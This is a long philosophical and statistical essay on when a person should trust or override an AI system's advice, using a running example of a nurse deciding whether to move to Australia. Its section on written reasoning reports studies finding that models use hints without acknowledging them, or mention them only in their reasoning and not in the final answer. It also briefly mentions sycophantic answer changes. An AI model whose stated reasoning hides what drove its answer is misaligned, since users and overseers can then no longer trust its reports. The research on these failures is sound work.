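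Evidence is available to the nurse for the facts about Australia, but not for the choice itself. Computational reliabilism therefore supports the arrangement that gave her the best chance of choosing well, in which she takes the facts from the system and judges her situation herself.

### Which process is reliable?

Reliability has to belong to a type of process, because a single answer is either right or wrong. But the process behind any answer can be described as many different types. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system correctly answers 92% of all questions, 85% of questions about Australia, 96% of questions about nurses' registration, and 70% of questions about the registration of nurses who trained in Britain. When it tells the nurse that she needs a further exam, it is answering a question that fits all four descriptions. Whether her belief comes from a reliable process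 therefore depends on which description we choose. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

The problem is fairly mild for the mole classifier, which does one task, although its accuracy may differ between light and dark skin. It is severe for a general-purpose model, because the same network answers every question and its competence is so uneven that its success rate over a wide range of cases is a poor guide to how well it does on any narrow part of that range. Durán prefers to define reliability as a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, rather than as a past success rate. That doesn't help, because someone still has to decide which range is appropriate.

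In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An operator who knows the system's limits will treat the label with some caution, while a beginner may take it as beyond doubt. The same output is thus part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another, so we cannot learn how often the robot's users will be right by testing the robot alone.

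The nurse needs the narrowest type that she can recognise before she knows the answer and for which somebody has tested enough cases. A type that contained only her question today would be too narrow, because its success rate would be either 0% or 100% and she couldn't know which without knowing the answer. With the invented figures, she should go by the 70% if the test included enough nurses who trained in Britain. Otherwise she has only the 96%, and should be wary of it. This rule helps her decide whether to phone the regulator, though it doesn't settle what justification is.

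### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argued that a single egregious error can be reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates the worry with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software that worked properly on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 it failed when a number was too large for the space available to store it.

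Durán replies that such errors occur when the evidence of reliability was inadequate for the new conditions, of the wrong kind, or missing. NarxCare, a system that American doctors use to estimate the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged one woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had allowed for that when assessing the system. If an error does not recur when people run the algorithm again under similar conditions, Durán would attribute it to bad luck and keep the earlier assessment.

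It is too forgiving to dismiss an answer as bad luck because a language model gives it in only one run out of 50. If a million people each ask the question once, about 20,000 of them will get that answer.

Schmidt and Blatt more usefully propose that we should demand a higher success rate when the stakes are higher, just as Raz holds that we should check more. The kind of error matters as well as the rate. A mole classifier that sends people for needless biopsies in 2% of cases is safer than one that misses melanomas in 1% of cases.

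### The user who cannot see the evidence

Suppose the system is reliable about nursing exams, but the nurse has no idea that it is. On Goldman's theory, her belief is still justified, as it would be if she had good eyesight but had never tested it. Raz's knowability condition requires more, and so do Schmidt and Blatt, who hold that a responsible person needs her own reasons for thinking the process reliable. The two views are compatible. Goldman's theory is about whether a belief she already has is justified, but the nurse is still deciding whether to rely on the system, and she can't base that decision on evidence she doesn't have.

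The user can hardly collect the indicators herself. Schmidt and Blatt would give the job to certifiers, independent institutions that assess a system together with its users. This is close to Levy's proposal for institutions that vouch for experts, but Schmidt and Blatt also specify what a certifier must see. Developers should give it a "construction model" that lists the system's main components, the crucial design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. Reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency, but to the certifier rather than the user.

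Certification can fail too. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients had the usual reasons for trusting a doctor, but those reasons were worthless because her degree was fake.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that reliability is enough, even when the evidence for it is good. On a view that Koskinen finds convincing, scientists can acceptably depend on one another because colleagues can take responsibility for what they do. Scientists also depend on instruments, but somebody understands each instrument and takes responsibility for it. Nobody fully understands an opaque AI system, and the system cannot take responsibility for what it does.

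Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an extra factor, such as goodwill or commitment. The nurse does not need the extra factor if she has good evidence for relying on the system. But responsibility is some evidence of reliability, because a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to take care over an unusual case that no test has covered. Making developers liable for bad advice would create part of that incentive, though a company cannot attend to each answer as a doctor can attend to each patient.

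In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira is less worried about people following guidance they don't understand. A child who avoids the stove only because her parents told her to is as safe from being burned by it as a child who understands heat. Ferreira calls the first case mere conformity and the second knowing conformity, and argues that mere conformity is often valuable because it lets people benefit from thinking that others have done. But the first child has no reason to be careful with a hot iron. Ferreira also assumes that the process works, and thinks we can judge whether it does only by its outcomes. The argument shows that following inscrutable guidance can be sensible, but the nurse still needs evidence about the outcomes.

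### What the losers of a decision deserve to hear

The nurse can ignore her chatbot, but many people can't choose whether an algorithm makes decisions about them. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Explanation tools are meant to provide motivating reasons. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model around a single decision and may indicate, for example, that a rejected applicant would have got a loan with a higher income. But the simple model resembles the algorithm only near that case, so it doesn't show what produced the decision.

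On their view, Tom should get a normative reason, such as that other patients need the kidney more or would live longer with it. Appeal courts similarly assess the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and do not usually ask what moved the judge. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They would require a justification for decisions about scarce organs, but not for every automated share trade. Having to justify a decision forces the decision-maker to say something that others can challenge, and it shows respect for the person who loses out.

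This is persuasive about what Tom should be told, but less persuasive about how anyone would find out whether it is true. In one of Babic and colleagues' own examples, a simple, otherwise fair algorithm for the organ queue penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They point out that understanding this algorithm would reduce people's trust in it, so understanding is not sufficient for trust. But trust ought to fall in this case, and people could see why only because they could read the algorithm. A review of a thousand outcomes might have missed the flaw, since few patients drive such cars. Tom also needs to know what information the algorithm had about him. If his file wrongly lists a heart condition, even a perfectly justified rule will put him in the wrong place in the queue.

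### What inspection adds

Inspection helps most where past results are misleading. Durán cites an image classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background. It would have scored very well on test photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. Durán also describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care those patients received, so a doctor who concluded that they needed less care would have been badly wrong. More testing on the same records would only have confirmed the rating.

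Durán and Jongsma object that tools for explaining opaque systems are themselves opaque, so they only move the problem. But an opaque tool can still be useful if people can test it. If the tool indicates that a classifier relies on snow, a tester can paste a husky into a snowy field and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Inspection then becomes one more source of evidence about reliability. Sometimes a simple model that people can read performs as well as an opaque one, and Babic and colleagues favour using it for critical decisions. They add that such models are hard to find for text and images.

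### Whether a model's written reasoning removes the opacity

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this written reasoning faithful when it reflects what determined the answer. If it were faithful, the nurse's cousin could go through it line by line, as she can with the visa rules.

Researchers have several ways of testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers ask for an answer without reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or the filler, the model probably did not depend on the text. In another kind of test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for instance that a professor favours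 option B. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports earlier results for two models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young then gave 498 questions with six kinds of hint to 12 models with public parameters. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, it was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

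Users often read only the final answer, which can leave out what the longer reasoning contains. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

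In 92.5% of its cases, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best model in the other study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. Anyone who read only its answers would have thought it one of the least open models.

These percentages are rough. The second study searched for keywords such as "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, and a model might have chosen some of the wrong answers without any hint. Young also notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But no plausible correction to the percentages would show that the written reasoning is a complete record.

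Hints are also a harsh test, because a model can use one without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to how a model did a long tax calculation than to why it thinks Melbourne would suit the nurse. The model could have settled on yes because she sounded eager, and then written a sensible list of advantages.

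Even faithful reasoning can be wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers across models and sets of questions. On one of its measures, which concerns the final answer, models were more unfaithful when they were less certain (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). Developers might be able to use that to flag doubtful answers, but the nurse can't measure it.

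She can use reasoning that someone can check without knowing how the model reached its answer. If the system cites the regulator's rule and applies it to her training, her cousin can look up the rule and check each step, whether or not the model really reasoned that way. Young describes a method that goes further: a model turns a problem into a computer program, and the program produces the answer. The written steps are then the ones that determined the result, although the model may still have translated the problem wrongly. This method would suit calculating the nurse's tax bill. But she has no rule to look up or program to run if the system says she will feel at home within a year. Its reasons may still remind her of something she had overlooked, such as how far she would be from her father.

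## Philosophical analysis: should a better judge's verdict replace your own or be weighed with it?

Suppose the nurse has read the regulator's website and thinks she doesn't need the exam. The system answers that she does, and she has good evidence that it is right about such questions more often than she is. According to Raz, its verdict should replace her own reasons. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with what she read.

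A person who lets the system's verdicts replace her own reasons only has to establish that the system is the better judge of a certain range of questions. If she weighs the verdicts with her reasons instead, she also has to decide in each case whether her reasons are good enough to outweigh the verdict, even though she is the weaker judge of those questions.

### The argument from track records

Raz defended pre-emption by counting mistakes. Your rate of mistakes falls to a better judge's rate when you follow that judge but stays at your own, higher rate when you contradict the judge, so you do best by never contradicting. Raz considered a compromise in which you treat the authority's reasons as, say, 20% stronger than they seem. He rejected it because you would still make mistakes at your own rate wherever you disagreed, as long as you knew nothing else that bore on who was right.

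In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) extends this argument from action to belief. She allows that an object such as a satellite navigation device can be an authority, so presumably a chatbot can be too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system is right about 85% of yes-or-no questions on registration and the nurse about 75%, and that their errors are independent. Only the system is right in 21.25% of cases (0.85 × 0.25), and only the nurse is right in 11.25% (0.15 × 0.75). They therefore disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the system is right in about 65% of those. If she always follows the system, she is right 85% of the time. If she overrides it in a random half of their disagreements, her accuracy falls to 80%, and if she overrides it in all of them, it falls to 75%. Overriding therefore lowers her accuracy on average unless something distinguishes the cases in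 which she is right.

Her own opinion is still worth having. The system is right 94% of the time when she agrees with it and 65% of the time when she doesn't. If she discards her view, she will be 85% confident either way and won't know which answers to call the regulator about. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's general argument that an authority's word together with an independent good reason supports a belief better than the authority's word alone.

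The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that Raz's argument suits a decision with only two options, such as whether to sell shares, but that with beliefs one can also suspend judgement. Zagzebski replied that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that we do best to suspend when it does. Her reply doesn't quite meet the objection here, because the system hasn't taken the nurse's disagreement into account, and that disagreement lowers the system's chance of being right from 85% to 65%.

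### When errors overlap, and when she knows something the system doesn't

People and AI systems often find the same questions hard. The table keeps the same two accuracies and varies how often the nurse and the system are both wrong.

| Both wrong | They disagree | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% (independent errors) | 32.5% | 65% | 94% |
| 10% | 20% | 75% | 87.5% |
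| 15% (she is wrong whenever the system is) | 10% | 100% | 83% |

The more their errors overlap, the less likely she is to be right when she overrides, and the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. Overriding every time lowers her accuracy by 10 percentage points in every row, because that is the gap between their accuracies. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experimental evidence that people neglect this kind of overlap, so they probably find agreement too reassuring.

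If their errors are independent, she gains by overriding the system on one kind of question only when she is right about that kind more often than it is. Suppose a fifth of the questions concern paperwork she handles at work. She is right about 95% of those and 70% of the rest, which still averages 75%, while the system is right about 85% of both. If she trusts herself on paperwork and the system on everything else, she is right 87% of the time. If she has overrated herself and is right about only 80% of the paperwork questions, the same policy gives 84%, slightly worse than the 85% she would get by always following the system.

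A defender of pre-emption can accept all this. In Raz's sense, a system can be an authority on some matters and not others, so it isn't an authority for the nurse on paperwork. She also need not defer to a system that is barely better than she is. Jäger doubts that someone who is right 80% of the time is an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Zagzebski (2023), in *A vallási autoritás modern kori védelme*, the Hungarian translation of a 2016 essay, also allows that deferring may be unwise when the advantage is so slight, because it is hard to be sure that the advantage exists. Deferring would gain the nurse two more right answers in a hundred, and she would need a very long track record to confirm that the system's lead was real.

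Her knowledge of her own case is harder to handle, because she can't sort it by subject in advance. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take a different route and that 5,500 feet was enough, and set off without explaining. Bocheński followed, which was probably wise because the instructor knew the route by heart, but the instructor may not have known Bocheński's reasons.

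Suppose the nurse did part of her training in Ireland and didn't mention it, and that such training reverses the right answer in 60% of cases. The system's answer is then right only 43% of the time (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60), even though its general record hasn't changed. That isn't yet a reason to go with her own answer, because she can type in the missing fact and ask again. Bocheński could hardly do that once his instructor was in the air.

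### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange argues that the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger for AI. People who know that a system has a good record may assume it has already taken their reasons into account, and it shows none of the hesitation that might warn them that it hasn't. On his total evidence view, a user should defer to the system unless the question is outside its validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't take into account.

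This is closer to pre-emption than it sounds, because if none of the four grounds applies, the nurse follows the verdict however strong her own reasons seem. Pre-emptionists make exceptions too. Zagzebski would have you stop treating your doctor as an authority if the doctor told you to take 4,000 pills. So a lot depends on whether a novice can tell when one of Lange's grounds applies.

The nurse needs to know what testers have covered to notice a domain mismatch. A hospital can read on a mole classifier's label that its makers tested it only on adults, and avoid using it on children. A general chatbot has no such label, and its answers sound much the same whether or not it is reliable in that area.

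The nurse can catch some signs of unreliability without expertise, such as contradictions. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, gives an example from early 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were useful for medical staff but not for the healthy public. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, pointed out that the advice was inconsistent, and the agency changed it in April. But if a system makes the same mistake every time, there is no inconsistency for the nurse to notice.

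She can easily see when authorities conflict, but she also has to know that they are comparably reliable, which is the novice–expert problem again. If she knows this, her own view becomes valuable. Two systems that are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, disagree in about a quarter of cases, and each is then as likely to be right as the other. If her errors are also independent of theirs, she can break the tie and be right 75% of the time in those cases. The real figure is probably lower, since questions that divide the systems tend to be hard for her as well. This case is still awkward for strict pre-emption, because someone who has put her own reasons aside can't use them to break the tie.

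She is best placed to override the system on the ground of new evidence, at least when the facts are about her own life. This ground is also the easiest to abuse, because she never tells the system everything, and if any omitted fact counted, she could override it whenever she liked. Only facts that might change the answer should count, and in the exam case she may not know which facts those are. Lange suggests that she ask the system for an updated assessment. She should state the fact neutrally in a new conversation, since a sycophantic system may change its answer merely because she objected. Her father's forgetfulness, by contrast, plainly bears on whether to go to Melbourne, and she is more likely than the system to know how much it matters.

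Lange concludes that few current systems meet his requirements for being an authority. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation.

### A habit of following

Quigley doubts that anyone can list in advance the questions on which to defer. He imagines a government that restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman lives beside a district boundary, and someone she loves is ill and without proper care a few streets away on the other side. She is no expert on epidemics, and the restrictions are reasonable. But she has what Quigley calls accidental expertise, knowledge of her own situation that no general rule could take into account.

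Raz allowed people to disobey an authority when its mistake is so clear that they can see it without going through the reasoning. Quigley replies that many mistakes are merely suspicious, and that the sensible response to suspicion is to think, which pre-emption rules out. He also revives a compromise that Raz rejected, in which a person allows for her own bias by disobeying only when she is, say, 75% sure, rather than 51%. Raz had assumed that she has no further relevant information, but such information is what makes her sure.

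Quigley proposes replacing strict exclusion with a habit of deferring that unusual circumstances can interrupt, just as most commuters don't think about their route unless they see roadworks ahead. Once something interrupts the habit, the person may consider any reason, and she may still decide to defer because she doesn't know enough to do better.

This seems right for the nurse, and more realistic than asking her to weigh every answer. But it has a weakness with AI, because it relies on her noticing a reason for doubt, like the roadworks. A wrong answer about her exam may look just like the forty right answers before it, and those forty will have strengthened the habit. Quigley grants that habits can become too entrenched. Suspicion also doesn't make her a better judge. In the example with independent errors, she should go with her own answer only if she is right more than 85% of the time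 in cases like this one. Otherwise, she should treat her suspicion as a reason to check.

Some philosophers who follow Aristotle think she should do more of her own thinking than this. They hold that exercising judgement is part of living well, and that people lose the ability if they stop practising. They propose that she work out her own answer, compare it with the system's, try to understand any difference, and lean towards the system where it is evidently superior. They would recommend this even if the AI were perfect. They answer the complaint that her reasoning would then be wasted effort by pointing out that people walk for their health when they could drive. With today's imperfect systems, answering before she looks also shows her whether she is in the 94% group or the 65% group. The method isn't worth the effort for trivial choices, such as which plug adapter to buy.

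### What people do when they can override a more accurate AI

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used non-generative AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better.

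Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The experiments varied greatly, and many involved working with an AI rather than accepting or rejecting its verdict, so these averages are only indirect evidence about overriding. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is also how the nurse does best, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the difference.

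Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied overriding directly in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysing more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The numbers happen to be close to those in the worked example. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases, made up of 21% in which the AI was right and 13% in which it was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not well. On those averages, their accuracy rose about 4.5 percentage points over deciding alone, when always following the AI would have raised it by 8.

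Berger and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a person and the AI answered separately and a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's advice, settled any disagreement. This method was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. The nurse could do the same by asking her cousin the question without mentioning either answer.

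Overconfidence probably explains part of the reluctance to switch. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that it can make people's first judgement too extreme and then make them give that judgement too much weight. People also make the opposite mistake of deferring too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%.

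Knowing more than the algorithm helps only those who use the knowledge well. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of judges deciding whom to jail before trial. Information from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, helped predict the decisions of the judges who performed better, which suggests they were using it. The judges who performed worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address. They presumably also thought they had noticed something important, but an address does little to predict who will misbehave before trial.

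The AI's confidence might be a better guide to when to override it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which people received advice from several AIs. Each AI was right 66% of the time, but they differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The better the confidence did this, the more often people ended up more accurate than both the AI and their own first answers.

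## Statistical theory: how long a track record must be

The nurse's 75% and the system's 85% are invented figures. To replace them with real ones, she and the system would have to answer the same questions separately, and someone would have to score both sets of answers. Raz's condition then becomes the statistically testable hypothesis that the system is right more often than she is on questions of this kind.

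### Why only disagreements count

A question that both get right, or both get wrong, favours neither of them. All the evidence comes from the questions that only one of them gets right. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, published what became the standard test for such pairs. Call b the number of questions that only the system gets right, and c the number that only the nurse gets right. If the two are equally good, each of these questions is like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how lopsided the tosses are:

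(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Researchers conventionally call a result above 3.84 significant, because two equally good judges would produce one that high only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a person and an AI system answer 40 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 13, with the system right on 9 and the person right on 4. The squared difference between 9 and 4, divided by 13, is about 1.9, which is not statistically significant. A fair coin tossed 13 times splits at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time.

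Even a long test can provide little evidence. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of selecting video frames for a model on 200 questions. The results differed on only 35 questions, where one method did better on 18 and the other on 17, so the comparison could reliably have detected only gaps of about 8 percentage points or more.

### How many cases the nurse would need

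Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases. If d is the share of cases that only one judge gets right and g is the true gap in accuracy, the number is about

7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally accurate judges and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size g. With accuracies of 85% and 75% and independent errors, d is 0.325 and g is 0.10, so the nurse needs about 250 scored cases. Roughly 80 of them will be disagreements, and she can expect the system to be right in about 65% of those.

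| System right | Nurse right | Both wrong | Cases needed | Disagreements among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 3.75% (independent errors) | 250 | 80 |
| 85% | 75% | 10% | 150 | 30 |
| 95% | 75% | 1.25% (independent errors) | 45 | 13 |
| 80% | 78% | 4.4% (independent errors) | 6,500 | 2,200 |

A short track record can be enough to show a large lead. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports 115 paired scorings of consultations on simulated cases. The AI scored higher in 107, the human in 5, and 3 were ties, which the test excludes. Some scorings covered the same cases, so the 115 are not all independent, but luck can't explain a split of 107 to 5.

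A nurse who changed jobs every two years through a 45-year career would do so about 22 times, far short of the 250 decisions needed to detect a ten-point lead. A patient who faced one serious treatment choice a year would need 250 years. Nobody can therefore learn from their own life that a system has such a lead on choices like these, though the nurse could work through 250 factual questions about tax and registration in a few weekends.

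She may not need to meet a researcher's standard. She has to follow either her own judgement or the system's, and if mistakes in either direction are equally bad, she does best on average by following whichever is more likely to be better. If she began by treating every rate at which the system might win their disagreements as equally likely, the 9–4 split would make it about 91% probable that the system wins more than half of them. That is enough for deciding which form to send. A hospital that wants to bind its doctors to a system's verdicts should require stronger evidence, since Raz ties the amount of inquiry to the importance of the matter.

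Deferring also has drawbacks, so a tiny lead may not justify it. *The Imitation Game for Educational AI* (2025) describes a test of whether AI can predict students' mistakes as well as human experts do. The AI wins only if its lead exceeds a chosen margin. If the nurse wanted to confirm a lead of more than 5 points and the true lead was 10, she would need about 1,000 cases, because she would have to detect a gap of 5 points rather than 10, and halving the gap quadruples the number of cases.

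### Failures that have not happened yet

In the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that after n operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This rule of three holds because, if the complication rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

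*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 has had a cardiac arrest, but by the rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The nurse might well stop checking after 40 right answers in a row, when the error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. If one case fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total. Restarting the count after a failure is valid only if the developer has changed the system, and then the earlier successes no longer count either.

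Some kinds of failure may not have appeared in testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind. An ordinary 95% limit on that chance fails if testers keep checking it and stop as soon as it seems low enough, because each check could give a low limit by luck. Li and colleagues' limit holds however often testers check it. They tried it on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. Testers would have needed about 3,000 sessions, on average, to establish that the next one had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind.

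### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that missing a melanoma is as bad as 50 needless biopsies, and that a doctor and an AI each judge 1,000 moles, 20 of which are melanomas. These figures are invented.

| | Melanomas missed | Needless biopsies | Right overall | Total cost, in biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 199 | 80% | 249 |
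| AI | 6 | 94 | 90% | 394 |

The AI makes half as many mistakes as the doctor, a clear advantage by McNemar's test. It is still the worse judge, and would be the better one only if a missed melanoma were less bad than 21 needless biopsies. The thousand cases also provide very little evidence about missed melanomas, the most serious mistake. At most seven patients had a melanoma that only one of the two missed, and seven tosses of a fair coin split 6 to 1 or more unevenly one time in eight.

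When the stakes are high, rare errors can do most of the harm, because total harm depends on how severe an error is as well as how often it happens. An error that is a thousand times worse than a minor one and happens once in a thousand cases does as much total harm as a minor error in every case. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand takes 3,000 cases without that error.

How much worse one mistake is than the other is a value judgement, and experts disagree about it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when that probability reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different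 countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so some would accept up to 19 operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, and others only 1.5. Two patients could therefore see the same track record and rightly disagree about whether to follow the system.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, scored AI systems by the harm their advice could do on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, and a patient is unlikely to notice what is missing from an otherwise sensible answer. But doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Raz's condition is comparative, so a patient with no other access to a specialist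 might reasonably follow advice that would be too risky for someone who can see one tomorrow.

### Forecasts that come with a probability

A system that states how sure it is gives its user more information than an average does. The Brier score measures such forecasts by the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper measure because forecasters get their best expected score by giving the correct probabilities.

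Suppose a system forecasts whether each of five nurses who moved abroad will come home within a year.

| Nurse | Forecast | Came home? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| B | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| C | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| D | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| E | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.55, so the Brier score is 0.11. One of its two parts, calibration, compares each stated probability with the share of those forecasts that came true. Half of the 60% group came home and none of the 10% group did, so both probabilities were off by 0.1, and this part is 0.1², or 0.01.

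The other part reflects discrimination, or how well the system separates those who come home from those who don't. If a share r of a group comes home, the uncertainty left within the group is r(1 − r). That is 0.25 for A and B and zero for the other three, so the average over the five nurses is 0.10.

A rival system that gave all five nurses a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated, since one of the five came home. It would still score 0.16, entirely because it failed to distinguish between them. Van Calster and colleagues give an example of the opposite fault. If someone divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, it would rank patients exactly as well as before, but doctors who used it would avoid the larger operation even for women at extremely high risk.

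A well-calibrated system can be worth following even if it is no more accurate overall than its user. Suppose the nurse and the system are each right 75% of the time. The system reports 95% confidence on half of the questions and 55% on the rest, and it is right at those rates. If the nurse is right 75% of the time on both halves, she can raise her accuracy to 85% by following the system where its confidence is high and relying on herself elsewhere. The benefit shrinks if the same questions are hard for both. If she is right on 90% of the first half and 60% of the second, the same policy makes her right only 77.5% of the time.

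Confidence is useless for this purpose unless confident judgments are right more often. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had done better with real visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when they were highly confident. An AI judge that answered only the half of the cases it was surest about scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score is modest but still useful to someone choosing between the pages. Before the researchers added this filter, the AI's confidence didn't track its accuracy either.

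Measuring calibration also requires a long record. If a system is right about 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence, the share it gets right in a sample of 100 such claims could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Scored tests on thousands of questions can measure current models' calibration much more precisely.

### Borrowing other people's cases

Pooling the cases of 250 nurses who each faced one job offer can provide a long enough track record, which no single nurse could supply. But a nurse who relies on that record has to ask whether those nurses resemble her and whether their questions resemble hers.

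Suppose the system beats users by 10 points on average. It could lead by 13 points among the nine in ten users who know little about moving abroad and trail by 17 points among the one in ten who have done it before. A nurse who had moved abroad before and relied on the pooled figure would defer to a worse judge. Researchers would have to collect 2,500 cases to find 250 like hers.

Pooling other people's cases also doesn't measure her own accuracy. Even if those cases made it certain that the system is right on 85% of questions like hers, and she is right on 75%, she would need about 110 scored answers of her own to show that she is less accurate. Without that record, she has to assume that she is about as accurate as people with similar experience, which people are often reluctant to do.

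Kotawala's formula treats the test cases as a random sample of the cases that matter, and each as a separate piece of evidence. But a model tends to get questions on the same subject right or wrong together. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on a test of about 12,000 questions. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after accounting for how questions were grouped by subject. Similarly, 250 questions about one Australian visa are much weaker evidence of a system's judgement about moving abroad than 250 questions about many countries.

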